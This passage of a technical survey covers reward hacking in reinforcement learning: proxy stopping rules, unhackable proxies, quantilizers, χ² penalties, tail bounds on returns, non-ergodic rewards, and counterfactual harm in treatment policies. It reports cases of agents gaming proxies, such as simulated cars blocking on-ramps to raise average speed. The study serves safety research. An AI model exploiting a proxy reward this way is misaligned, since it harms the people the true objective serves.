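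This caution means the algorithm may stop while the true return could still rise. If minutes watched had been exactly what viewers wanted, continuing would have raised their return from 9.11 to 10. The algorithm would still have stopped at the same point, because any reward function within 50° could be the true one. With the ratings in the table, always recommending the documentary would give a true return of 10, but the stopping rule doesn't help to find that policy.

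In tests on the same problems, the rule led to no drop in true return, though numerical errors left 320 data points without a result. But stopping early often meant forgoing much of the true reward, about 44% on average in the cliff problems and about 10% in those with random transitions. The median loss in the latter was only around 0.1%, so a minority of cases accounted for most of the loss. Losses tended to be smaller when the angle was small.

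The researchers generated both reward functions themselves, so they could calculate the angle. Anyone else has to estimate it, perhaps by asking experts to judge a sample of behaviour. According to the paper, if the estimate is too low, the result can be as bad as optimising without the rule. With an assumed angle of 10°, the video site's threshold would be 1.3, and the algorithm would keep optimising until it recommended only clickbait.

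Low error on the training data also doesn't guarantee that a learned reward will produce a good policy. Lukas, summarising a 2025 ICML paper written with five co-authors, gives a formula for how small a reward model's average error must be to guarantee one. If the training data cover a million combinations of state and action equally, the average error must be below about 7 hundred-millionths of the reward's range to ensure that the policy falls short of the best possible by no more than 10% of the gap between best and worst. This is a worst-case calculation, and Lukas expects deep learning to do better in practice.

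The stopping rule also requires computing or estimating occupancy measures, which takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results in large problems. Karwowski and his co-authors recommend their methods mainly where avoiding the drop in true reward is essential, and say that optimising a wrong reward may cause other failures they did not study.

### Same occupancy, different runs

A guarantee on average true reward does not rule out a bad single run. Suppose a run has two steps, and at each step one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. One policy flips a coin to choose the first action, then repeats that action. The other flips a coin at each step.

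| | Flip once | Flip at each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of returning 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of returning 1 | 0% | 50% |
| Chance of returning 2 | 50% | 25% |
| Mean return | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 1 | 0.5 |

Both policies take the rewarded action with probability one half at each step, so they have the same occupancy measure. Expected return depends only on that measure, so they have the same expected return under every reward function. But over two steps, flipping once makes a run with no reward twice as likely. Over 100 steps, the flip-once policy returns either 0 or 100, while the other returns between 40 and 60 in about 96% of runs.

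Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, draw the same distinction for an agent in a hallway, which can either pick a direction once and stick with it, which requires memory, or choose again at every step. For policies without memory, the occupancy measure does determine the policy, and therefore the whole distribution of returns, but the stopping rule still depends only on the mean. If the proxy is exactly the true reward, θ is zero and the algorithm continues for as long as expected return rises, even if that takes it all the way from the steady policy to the jackpot policy.

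### Unhackable proxies

A designer wouldn't need a stopping rule if the proxy always ranked policies correctly. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy *hackable* if some policy has a higher expected proxy return than another but a lower expected true return. Otherwise, the proxy is *unhackable*.

In their example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and its owner values each room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on it than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot can't randomise which rooms it cleans. If it can, this proxy is hackable too, because a worse policy can score higher on it. Cleaning only the attic, with a probability of 10%, has an expected return of 0.1 on both the proxy and the true reward,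 while always cleaning only the kitchen returns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies includes all the randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same score. This follows from linearity, because if the two reward directions differ at all, some small change to the policy will raise one return and lower the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because those sets still allow such a change.

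Earlier work found that some useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds an exception. The result fails if the policies' occupancy measures all lie on one line, because a reward can then only rise, fall or stay constant along it. The same paper proves a similar impossibility result for agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment. For these agents, even a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee that a useful safe model exists.

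These theorems show that a misleading pair of policies exists, but training may never encounter it. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict. They conclude that, in practice, designers must limit either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports this by showing that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy's expected value causes a catastrophe, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy still leads to better results than people achieve today.

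### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* limits optimisation by sampling from familiar behaviour. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came up with the idea, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The designer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. The agent ranks these actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q.

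A quantilizer makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. For any cost that can't be negative, expected cost therefore rises by at most the same factor, even if nobody has specified the cost. If q = 0.01 and the base distribution's expected cost is 0.001, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.1.

The bound is useful only if the base distribution rarely causes serious harm. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that people may forget to include some failures in a reward function, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If harm depends on a particular sequence of choices, each choice can multiply the sequence's probability by up to 1/q, so three choices with q = 0.1 can make it 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution.

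An expected cost of 0.1 could mean a cost of 1 in one run out of ten, or a cost of 100 in one run out of a thousand. The expected cost does put some limit on how often large costs occur, which the next section works out.

### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also starts from existing behaviour, assuming that the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated (r > 0) across the states and actions that a base policy visits. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. But when a learning algorithm maximised average speed in a traffic simulator, the self-driving cars blocked the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while cars queued on the ramps waited indefinitely.

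Their theorem limits the damage by measuring how far the new policy departs from the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) )

Both gains are changes in expected return relative to the base policy, scaled to an average per step. Each is measured in standard deviations of its reward across the situations the base policy visits. This standard deviation describes how much reward varies between situations, not how much returns vary between runs. The distance χ² is the average of η(new)/η(base) − 1 over the new policy's time, with both occupancy measures scaled to add up to 1. A χ² of 2 means that the new policy visits its typical situations about three times as often as the base policy did.

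With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.19 if χ² is 2. If χ² is 4, the lower bound drops to −0.25, so the new policy may be worse than the base policy. The theorem doesn't apply if the new policy does something the base policy never did.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the bound to design an algorithm that maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty for distance. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs at the penalty strength that worked best. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

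| Problem | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty turned a large loss into a gain over the base policy in all five problems. Choosing the best penalty strength requires knowing the true reward, which designers usually don't know, but Laidlaw and colleagues found that the penalty worked over a fairly wide range of strengths.

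What the penalty measured also mattered. The usual method for language models penalises changes in the probability of each action. That method failed to improve on the base policy in the insulin problem, where the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time looks like a small change, but over many steps it can push blood glucose far outside the healthy range. The occupancy measure reflects this because it includes the states the patient reaches.

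A good median doesn't rule out a bad training run. In the traffic problem, penalizing the states visited with KL divergence, which is gentler than χ², gave a median of −1.34, comfortably better than the base policy. But the standard deviation across the five training runs was 22.6, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

Later work also judges success by expected true return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct the proxy, and proves that the optimal policy for the repaired proxy has an expected true return no lower than that of a reference policy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) choose the policy that does best in the worst case across all reward functions that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their lower bound is slightly tighter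 than Laidlaw's, and in five test environments their policies had better worst-case returns than policies from Laidlaw's algorithm.

"Worst case" here means the worst reward function, and each reward function still scores a policy by its expected return. The flip-once and flip-each-step policies would get the same worst-case score.

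## What a bound on the average says about one run

If a quantilizer has an expected cost of 0.1 and its cost is never negative, it can cause a cost of 100 in at most one run in 1,000 on average, because a higher frequency would raise the expected cost above 0.1. The same arithmetic applies to any cost that is never negative, but the mean alone doesn't support a stronger conclusion about a single run.

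### Markov's and Cantelli's inequalities

The general form of this arithmetic is *Markov's inequality*. For a cost C that can't be negative and any threshold c above zero,

Pr(C ≥ c) ≤ E[C] / c

If the mean cost is at most 25, the probability that a run costs 250 or more is at most 25/250, or 10%. This is the tightest bound possible without knowing more about the policy, since a policy that costs 250 in one run out of ten and nothing in the others has a mean cost of exactly 25.

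Returns can be negative, so for them the inequality needs a highest possible return, G_max. The shortfall G_max − G is never negative, which gives

Pr(G ≤ g) ≤ (G_max − J) / (G_max − g)

If returns lie between 0 and 1 and their mean is 0.9, at most 20% of runs return 0.5 or less. For the jackpot policy, G_max is 10⁹ and J is 1,000, so the formula gives an upper bound of 99.9999% on the share of runs that return 0, and the policy reaches this bound.

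These probabilities are over runs of a fixed policy. Suppose a clinic knows only, with 95% confidence over the draw of its data, that the mean cost is at most 25. Then the chance that its first run has a cost of 250 or more is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5%.

Someone who also knows the standard deviation σ can use *Cantelli's inequality*:

Pr(G ≤ J − kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

With k = 3, a return three or more standard deviations below the mean has probability at most 10%. This bound is the best possible, because a policy that returns J − 3σ in 10% of runs and J + σ/3 in the rest has mean J and standard deviation σ.

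Knowing the shape of the distribution helps a lot:

| What is known about the return | Probability of falling three or more standard deviations below the mean |
| --- | --- |
| Mean and standard deviation | at most 10% |
| The same, and the distribution has a single peak | at most 4.4% |
| The distribution is normal | 0.13% |

The gap widens further into the tail. Cantelli's inequality guarantees a probability of at most one in a million only for returns about 1,000 standard deviations or more below the mean, while under a normal distribution the probability is already that low fewer than five standard deviations below it.

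Stronger bounds also hold when a return is the sum of many independent rewards of limited size. The policy that flips a coin at each of 100 steps has a mean return of 50, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a return of 30 or less to 0.03%. The flip-once policy has the same mean, but a single flip determines all its rewards, so it returns 0 half the time. Rewards within a run are often dependent, though less completely. For example, a robot that falls over at step 10 usually earns nothing for the rest of the run.

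### Variation between policies and within them

The σ in Cantelli's inequality has to describe the runs of the policy in question. If someone measures the spread across many training runs and many uses of each resulting policy, the total mixes two things:

Var(G) = Var(E[G | P]) + E[Var(G | P)]

The first term is the variance between policies. The second is the variance within a policy, which here combines luck with differences between people.

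Suppose two algorithms each produce one of two policies with equal probability.

| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean returns of its two policies | 70 or 130 | 90 or 110 |
| Standard deviation within each policy | 10 | 30 |
| Variance between policies | 900 | 100 |
| Variance within a policy | 100 | 900 |
| Total variance | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both algorithms have an overall mean of 100 and the same total variance, so these two figures can't distinguish them. But a user of algorithm A can train several times, test the resulting policies and keep one with a mean of 130. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 10% of that policy's runs will return 100 or less. Algorithm B's better policy has a mean of 110, and the inequality guarantees only that at most 10% of its runs will return 20 or less.

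### Computing the variance of a return

The variance of a policy's return can be calculated from equations, without simulation, if a model of the environment is available. Sobel derived these equations in 1982 for discounted problems, and *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) extends them to problems in which each run eventually ends.

The return from a state s is the reward there plus the discounted return from the next state, G = r + γG′. Averaging both sides gives the usual equation for the mean:

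J(s) = r(s) + γ × E[J(s′)]

Squaring both sides before averaging gives an equation for the mean squared return, M:

M(s) = r(s)² + 2γ × r(s) × E[J(s′)] + γ² × E[M(s′)]

The variance is M(s) − J(s)². When the state fixes the reward, this simplifies to

Var(s) = γ² × Var(J(s′)) + γ² × E[Var(s′)]

This is another between-and-within split. The first part comes from not knowing which state will follow, and the second from what happens after that.

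Suppose a robot earns 10 points for loading a parcel. With probability 0.9 the street is clear and it earns another 100. Otherwise the street is blocked and it earns either 100 or nothing, with equal probability. Without discounting, the expected return from the next state is 100 if the street is clear and 50 if it is blocked, which contributes a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 × 50² = 225. The remaining variance is 0 if the street is clear and 2,500 if it is blocked, or 250 on average. The variance of the total return is therefore 225 + 250 = 475. A direct calculation gives the same result, since the robot earns 10 points in total in 5% of runs and 110 in the others, and 0.05 × 0.95 × 100² = 475.

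The robot could lower this variance by throwing away 50 points whenever the street is clear. Both streets would then have the same expected return, leaving a variance of 250, but no run would be better and most would be worse. *Replay For Safety* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021) mentions a similar problem with penalties on variance, in which an agent that does exceptionally well early in a run may seek low rewards later to bring the total down. Variance is also awkward to optimise because Sobel's equation for it is not monotone (*A Finite-Sample Analysis of an Actor-Critic Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization*, 2024), so reducing the variance from one state can increase it from an earlier one.

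A policy with low variance can also risk a severe loss if the loss is rare enough. A loss of size L with a small probability p adds only about pL² to the variance. Suppose one policy returns 99 or 101 with equal probability, and another returns 100 except in one run in a million, when it returns −900. Their means differ by 0.001 and both have a variance of about 1. The return of −900 is about 1,000 standard deviations below the mean, and Cantelli's inequality allows a return that low in up to about one run in a million.

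### When the average is the right target

A defender of the mean can say that these examples average the wrong quantity. In expected-utility theory, a *utility function* assigns each outcome a number that represents how good it is, and the decision-maker chooses the option with the highest average utility. If the utility of a payment is its square root, the steady policy has an expected utility of about 31.6 and the jackpot policy about 0.03. A guarantee that expected utility will not fall would block the switch from the steady policy to the jackpot policy, which a guarantee on expected payment allows.

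Expected utility theory also covers decisions that someone makes only once. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) stress in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* that its classic justifications don't rely on averages over people or time. *Safety, Risk Awareness and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, a Berkeley dissertation, rejects expected return for planning without restarts because the law of large numbers doesn't apply to a single attempt. This is a good reason not to maximise average points or money, but it isn't an argument against maximising expected utility, which never relied on that law.

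In practice, designers rarely write rewards this way. A robot's reward might be 100 points per delivery minus 1 per time step, and probably nobody chose those numbers by asking what risk of injuring a pedestrian would be worth a faster delivery. Reinforcement learning also adds up rewards step by step, whereas the square root applies to the total. If rewards aren't discounted, a designer can solve this by including the running total in the state and rewarding each step with the increase in the total's square root.

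A utility function that reflects how bad disasters are can also have a very wide range, so Hoeffding's inequality requires far more data, as it did for the steady policy with a defect.

A designer can avoid deciding how bad a catastrophe is by using an all-or-nothing score, as in the Seldonian framework. If a run scores 1 when it contains a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, a bound on the mean score is also a bound on the probability that a run contains a catastrophe. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) cites a similar definition of risk, the probability that a run ends in an "error state" involving damage or injury.

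This is the best case for a guarantee on an average, but the guarantee covers only the catastrophes the designer thought to score, and it weights them all equally. With discounting, the expected cost also no longer equals the probability of catastrophe. At γ = 0.99, a catastrophe at step 100 counts as 0.37, so an expected discounted cost of 0.01 is compatible with a 2.7% chance of catastrophe at that step.

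### Many runs, correlated runs and lost futures

An operator that pools many small, independent runs has a more practical reason to care about the mean, because the standard deviation of the average of n runs is only σ/√n. But the total becomes more variable as n grows. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering his lunch colleagues a bet on a coin toss in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused but said he would accept 100 such bets. He would have had a more than 99% chance of coming out ahead, and the standard deviation per bet would have fallen from $150 to $15. But the standard deviation of the total would have risen to $1,500, and the largest possible loss to $10,000.

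Samuelson proved that the colleague couldn't consistently want all 100 bets if he would refuse a single one at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. Whatever happened in the first 99 bets, he would rather skip the last one. Knowing that, he would rather skip the 99th as well, and so on back to the first. The colleague needed smaller bets. A hundred bets of $1 against $2 have the same expected gain as the original bet, $50, and a standard deviation of $15. So the argument for the mean holds only if the stakes are small compared with the loss the operator can tolerate. Whoever bears the losses must also share in the gains, which patients on a dosing rule don't do.

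If runs are correlated, averaging stops helping. When every pair of runs has correlation ρ,

Var(average of n runs) = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation between runs is ρ = 0.1, the average of 1,000 runs varies about as much as the average of ten independent ones. A heatwave or a faulty sensor update that affects a whole fleet of vehicles could cause such correlation. Training only once has a similar effect, because someone who uses a single policy from algorithm A forever will average either 70 or 130 per run, rather than 100.

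An irreversible loss affects every later episode, so a run has to cover many episodes rather than one. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, imagine a delivery robot with two routes. The safe route always earns 80 points. The direct route earns 90, but each trip carries a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot, so it averages about 89 points. That is better per trip than the safe route, but a robot that always takes the direct route has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips.

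But if a run covers the robot's whole working life, the safe route has the higher expected return once at least 23 trips are planned. Over n planned trips, the expected total is 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) on the direct route and 80n on the safe one. Averaging over single trips is a mistake here because it leaves out the future earnings lost when the robot is destroyed. Heavy discounting has a similar effect because it gives those earnings little weight. If each trip counts for less than about 92% as much as the one before, the direct route has the higher expected return however many trips are planned.

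### A gamble with a growing mean and a shrinking typical result

A longer run doesn't always bring the outcome closer to the average. Suppose a player tosses a fair coin each round, and heads multiplies the player's money by 1.5 while tails multiplies it by 0.6. On average the money grows by 5% a round, so after 100 rounds the mean is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130 times the stake. But a typical player gets 50 heads and 50 tails. A head and a tail together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so this player ends with 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5% of the stake.

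A player needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead, which happens about 14% of the time. About 1% of players finish above the mean, and they account for roughly 98% of it. Pooling many players' results would work in principle, but it would take about two billion players to bring the standard error of the average down to a tenth of the mean.

Baumann and colleagues call such rewards *non-ergodic*. Rewards are ergodic when the average along one endless run equals the average across many runs at a given moment. In this gamble, the players' average money keeps growing while almost every player's money shrinks towards zero.

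If the player can choose what share of the money to risk each round, risking all of it gives the highest mean. Risking a quarter, the share given by the Kelly criterion, gives the fastest typical growth. The table gives results after 100 rounds as multiples of the starting money.

| Share risked each round | Mean | Typical result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 131 | 0.005 |
| A quarter | 3.5 | 1.9 |

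If a quarter is the baseline, a guarantee on average money allows the switch to risking everything.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, tested whether PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, has this problem. They trained it to choose the share, then ran each resulting policy 100 times. Each run lasted 1,000 rounds and started with 100 units of money.

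| Reward during training | Median final money | Mean final money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in money | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of money | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a transformation learned from data | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The policy trained on money itself ruined most players. It also had the lowest mean, but only because 100 runs were too few to include the rare huge wins. Over a million runs, its mean was about 48,010, well above the 15,883 measured for the logarithmic version. The 100-run test had therefore ranked these two policies in the wrong order even by their means.

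The logarithm works because it turns repeated multiplication into addition. When the designer doesn't know how rewards build up, the third method estimates how the size of the next change depends on the current total reward, then rescales the total so that its changes vary by roughly the same amount at every level. The exact results differed between training runs, and training with transformed rewards sometimes produced a policy that took no risks.

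The same method helped a little on a pole-balancing task. On a simulated robot arm, it produced a policy that still worked after the researchers lengthened part of the arm, while the standard policy failed. *Beyond expected value* (2025) instead adds an estimate of the growth rate along a single run to the usual objective. Baumann and colleagues note in their 2026 review that researchers have tried these methods only in fairly simple environments, and that nobody has a principled measure of how non-ergodic the usual benchmarks are. It is therefore hard to know how often non-ergodicity makes ordinary training go wrong.

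### Growth rate or utility?

Some of this work draws on "ergodicity economics", a programme led by Ole Peters, who co-wrote the 2023 paper. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) argues that people who maximise expected utility are certain to lose actual utility over time, unless their utility function matches the way their wealth grows. For the coin gamble, the matching function is the logarithm.

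Expected-utility theorists reply that not everyone should maximise the long-run growth rate. In *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, Toda (2023) considers an investor who divides money between a safe asset and a risky one. Maximising growth means putting a fraction (μ − r)/σ² in the risky asset, where μ and r are the expected returns of the risky and safe assets and σ is the risky asset's volatility. Maximising expected utility, for a standard family of utility functions, means dividing that fraction by the investor's risk aversion. With returns of 6% and 2% and a volatility of 20%, an investor maximising growth would put everything in the risky asset, while one maximising expected utility with a risk aversion of 4 would put in a quarter. The two rules agree only when risk aversion is 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility. Maximising growth can therefore involve much more risk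 than the person bearing it would like.

Samuelson (2011), in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, accepts that over enough rounds the growth maximiser will almost certainly end up richer than he will, but still prefers to follow his own taste for risk. The probability of ending up ahead doesn't measure how far behind the growth maximiser could be in the remaining cases.

Doctor and colleagues give a case in which choosing the process with the higher average growth rate is absurd. Process A multiplies $10,000 by 0.001 in each of three rounds and leaves practically nothing. Process B multiplies it by 10 in each round, except for a one in 10,000 chance each time of multiplying it by 10 to the power −200,000 instead. B pays $10 million with a probability above 99.9%, yet A has the higher average growth rate because the logarithm of B's rare multiplier is such a large negative number.

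These objections are convincing against growth as a universal goal, but they don't justify using average money as the target in the coin gamble. An expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility would risk a quarter of the money each round, the same fraction as under the growth rule. Over 100 rounds, the expected logarithm of the player's money rises by 0.62 if the player risks a quarter each round and falls by 5.3 if the player risks everything. A guarantee on the mean logarithm would therefore rule out the switch to risking everything, which the same kind of guarantee on mean money allowed.

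## Policies that help on average and harm some people

A guarantee on mean utility allows a policy to help some people at the expense of others. Saying that a treatment harmed a particular patient requires a comparison with what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment. Write Y(a) for the outcome a person would have under action a. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that action a harms a person if Y(a) is lower than Y(a'), where a' is a reference action such as the milder treatment. They measure this in two ways:

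harm rate = Pr( Y(a) < Y(a') )

harm value = E[ max( Y(a') − Y(a), 0 ) ]

Both cover all the people in a given state. The harm rate is the fraction who lose out, and the harm value is the average loss, counting everyone else's loss as zero. (The diabetes experiment described earlier had one simulated patient, so it couldn't show whether a policy helps some patients and harms others.)

In one example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 18 + 12 = 30, but at each step it leaves two of the four patients worse off than medication would, so the harm rate is 1/2. Surgery at the first step and medication at the second gives a total of 18 + 11 = 29 and a harm rate of 1/4. The policy can't give surgery only to the patients it helps, because all four are in the same state.

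Halving the harm rate lowers the total by one point, so the patients who needed surgery at the second step lose more than the other patients gain. Their losses don't count as harm, because harm is measured relative to medication. The comparison also covers only one step at a time, so an operation that leaves someone worse off this month but better off for years afterwards counts as harm.

### A better average with many people harmed

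To estimate the harm rate, Li and colleagues use a *Gaussian copula*, a model that links a person's two possible outcomes through a correlation ρ. If the outcomes under each action are also normally distributed, then

harm rate = Φ( (mean of a' − mean of a) / s )

s = √( σ(a)² + σ(a')² − 2ρσ(a)σ(a') )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between a person's two outcomes. Suppose surgery has a mean outcome of 60 and medication 55, both with a standard deviation of 20.

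| Correlation ρ | Harm rate of surgery | Harm value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 45% | 13.6 |
| 0 | 43% | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 29% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

Surgery is better on average in every row, but it may harm nearly half the patients or none. Each patient receives only one treatment, so a trial shows the distribution of outcomes under each treatment but never both outcomes for one person. A larger trial would not show which row is correct, because the expected results are the same in every row.

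The harm rate also reflects both luck and lasting differences between people. If two treatments have the same distribution of outcomes, the formula gives a harm rate of 50% for any ρ below 1. Switching from one to the other would then count as harming half the patients, even if outcomes differed only by luck.

### Penalising estimated harm

The algorithm has two stages. The first changes the recorded outcomes:

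1. Estimate the mean and standard deviation of the outcome for each state and action.
2. Choose a value for ρ and calculate the harm rate of each recorded action.
3. Subtract β times that harm rate from the recorded outcome, where β sets how much harm matters.

The second stage runs an existing method, *fitted Q-iteration*, on the changed data. It learns a function Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The method starts with a rough guess, such as zero everywhere. It then calculates a target for each record, the adjusted outcome plus γ times the highest Q in the next state, and fits a new Q to these targets. After many repetitions, the policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

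In the surgery example, a β of 15 gives a penalty of 6.4 points if ρ is 0 and 4.3 if ρ is 0.9. Surgery is ahead by 5 points before the penalty, so from the same data the algorithm would choose medication if ρ is 0 and surgery if ρ is 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ. They also prove that, under certain conditions and with enough data, the learned policy's harm rate comes close to that of the best policy for the penalised objective. The proof takes ρ as given, and if β is small, even that best policy may harm many people.

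The method was tested on 1,000 simulated individuals over 20 steps, and the test was repeated 100 times. The table gives results for the simpler of two simulations, with harm measured by its size.

| Policy | Discounted outcome | Average harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores harm | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| Penalty β = 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| Penalty β = 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| Penalty β = 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
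| Penalty β = 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |
| Random actions | 1.548 | 0.134 |

The smallest penalty reduced harm by 44% and the outcome by less than 2%. Beyond β = 0.5, harm stopped falling but the outcome kept falling, and eventually the policy did worse than random actions. In the other simulation, a β of 0.9 reduced harm by 64% and the outcome by 11%.

These simulations are an easy case because the state is enough to identify who would be harmed, which a doctor usually can't do. They set ρ to 1 and use equally large noise under both actions, so everyone in the same state responds identically to a change of action.

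The second test used five years of monthly records for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients and a choice of four drug combinations. The policy that ignored harm had an estimated outcome of 6.063 and a harm rate of 0.268. The historical treatment policy did worse on both, with 3.345 and 0.383. The harm-aware policies had these results:

| ρ | Outcome, β = 3 | Harm rate, β = 3 | Outcome, β = 7 | Harm rate, β = 7 |
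| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.324 | 0.122 | 5.095 | 0.065 |
| 0.5 | 5.317 | 0.126 | 4.901 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 5.701 | 0.130 | 5.066 | 0.077 |

The harm rate fell by between half and three quarters, but the outcome was 6% to 19% worse. Li and colleagues describe this as safer treatment "without compromising primary therapeutic effectiveness", which seems generous for a loss of up to 19%. Nobody can observe the harm rates, so they are calculated with the copula formula. The paper lists the same harm rate for the harm-ignoring policy at all three values of ρ, although the formula should give different ones, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

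### Bounds on the fraction harmed

In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) calculates every harm rate consistent with the data instead of assuming a correlation. He mainly considers outcomes with two values, such as survival and death. Suppose 50% of patients survive with medication and 60% with surgery. These rates are possible if surgery saves 10% of patients and harms nobody, but also if it saves 50% and kills 40% whom medication would have saved.

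Measured characteristics can narrow this range. If a fraction p₀ of a group would survive with medication and p₁ with surgery, the fraction that surgery harms is at least max(p₀ − p₁, 0) and at most min(p₀, 1 − p₁). Averaging these limits over groups gives the tightest possible bounds for the population. Suppose half the patients are younger and half older:

| Patients | Survive with medication | Survive with surgery | Harmed by surgery |
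| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Younger | 60% | 90% | 0–10% |
| Older | 40% | 30% | 10–40% |
| All, ignoring age | 50% | 60% | 0–40% |
| All, using age | 50% | 60% | 5–25% |

Taking age into account proves that giving everyone surgery would harm at least 5% of patients. Giving surgery only to younger patients raises overall survival to 65% and harms at most 5% of all patients compared with giving everyone medication. But this policy may still choose the wrong treatment for up to 20% of patients.

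Kallus proves that the bounds meet only in special cases, essentially when the measured characteristics make the outcome of at least one treatment certain. Otherwise a range remains even with unlimited data. Assuming that healthier patients tend to do better under either treatment can narrow this range. If the two outcomes aren't negatively correlated within either age group, surgery for everyone harms at most 17% instead of 25%. But no experiment can test that assumption either.

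Kallus applied the bounds to an experiment on counselling for unemployed people in France. The re-employment rate within six months was slightly higher with public counselling than with private counselling, so a government might reasonably switch to the public service. The lower bound on the fraction of people harmed by the switch was zero without data on the job seekers' characteristics, but with those data both the bound and its confidence limit were above zero. This is strong evidence that some people would stay unemployed because of the change.

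The bounds don't identify these people. Kallus suggests starting with groups for whom the change has a negative average effect.

### Comparing policies within subgroups

Average effects within a subgroup don't depend on ρ, so ordinary data is enough to estimate them. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (2024) uses this to choose among existing policies. It divides past participants into subgroups by starting state, looking for a division in which each subgroup's best candidate policy improves on the old policy as much as possible. A new participant then gets the policy that looks best for their subgroup.

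Small subgroups make such estimates noisy. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) warns that ranking subgroups by estimated benefit alone can make decisions unstable, and argues for using lower confidence bounds. With 1,000 returns between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's margin at 95% confidence was 0.039. Splitting the data into 20 groups of 50, and requiring all 20 bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, raises the margin to about 0.24. With a margin that wide, a clinic could easily fail to confirm a real improvement in any group.

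A subgroup average can hide harm just as a population average can. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) separates the differences that measured characteristics explain from those they don't, and subgroup averages capture only the first kind. In the example above, surgery might still kill up to one in ten younger patients who would have survived with medication.

### Should counterfactual harm guide decisions?

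Some researchers argue that a policy's average effect can't show whether it is harmless. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that any definition of harm based only on what actually happens must violate basic intuitions in some cases. Using a model learned from trial data, they found drug doses that were significantly less harmful than those chosen using average treatment effects, without a loss of efficacy. Kallus points out that a change with no average effect can still leave many people worse off, which matters for fairness and for whether people trust the institution that made the change.

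If the only outcomes are survival and death, and benefits and harms are weighted equally, counting benefits and harms leads to the same choice as comparing averages, because the fraction helped minus the fraction harmed equals the difference in survival rates with and without treatment. The choices can differ if harm gets extra weight. According to Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Ben-Michael and colleagues justify the extra weight by the principle "first, do no harm". Sarvet and Stensrud reply that withholding a treatment from someone it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to someone it would save.

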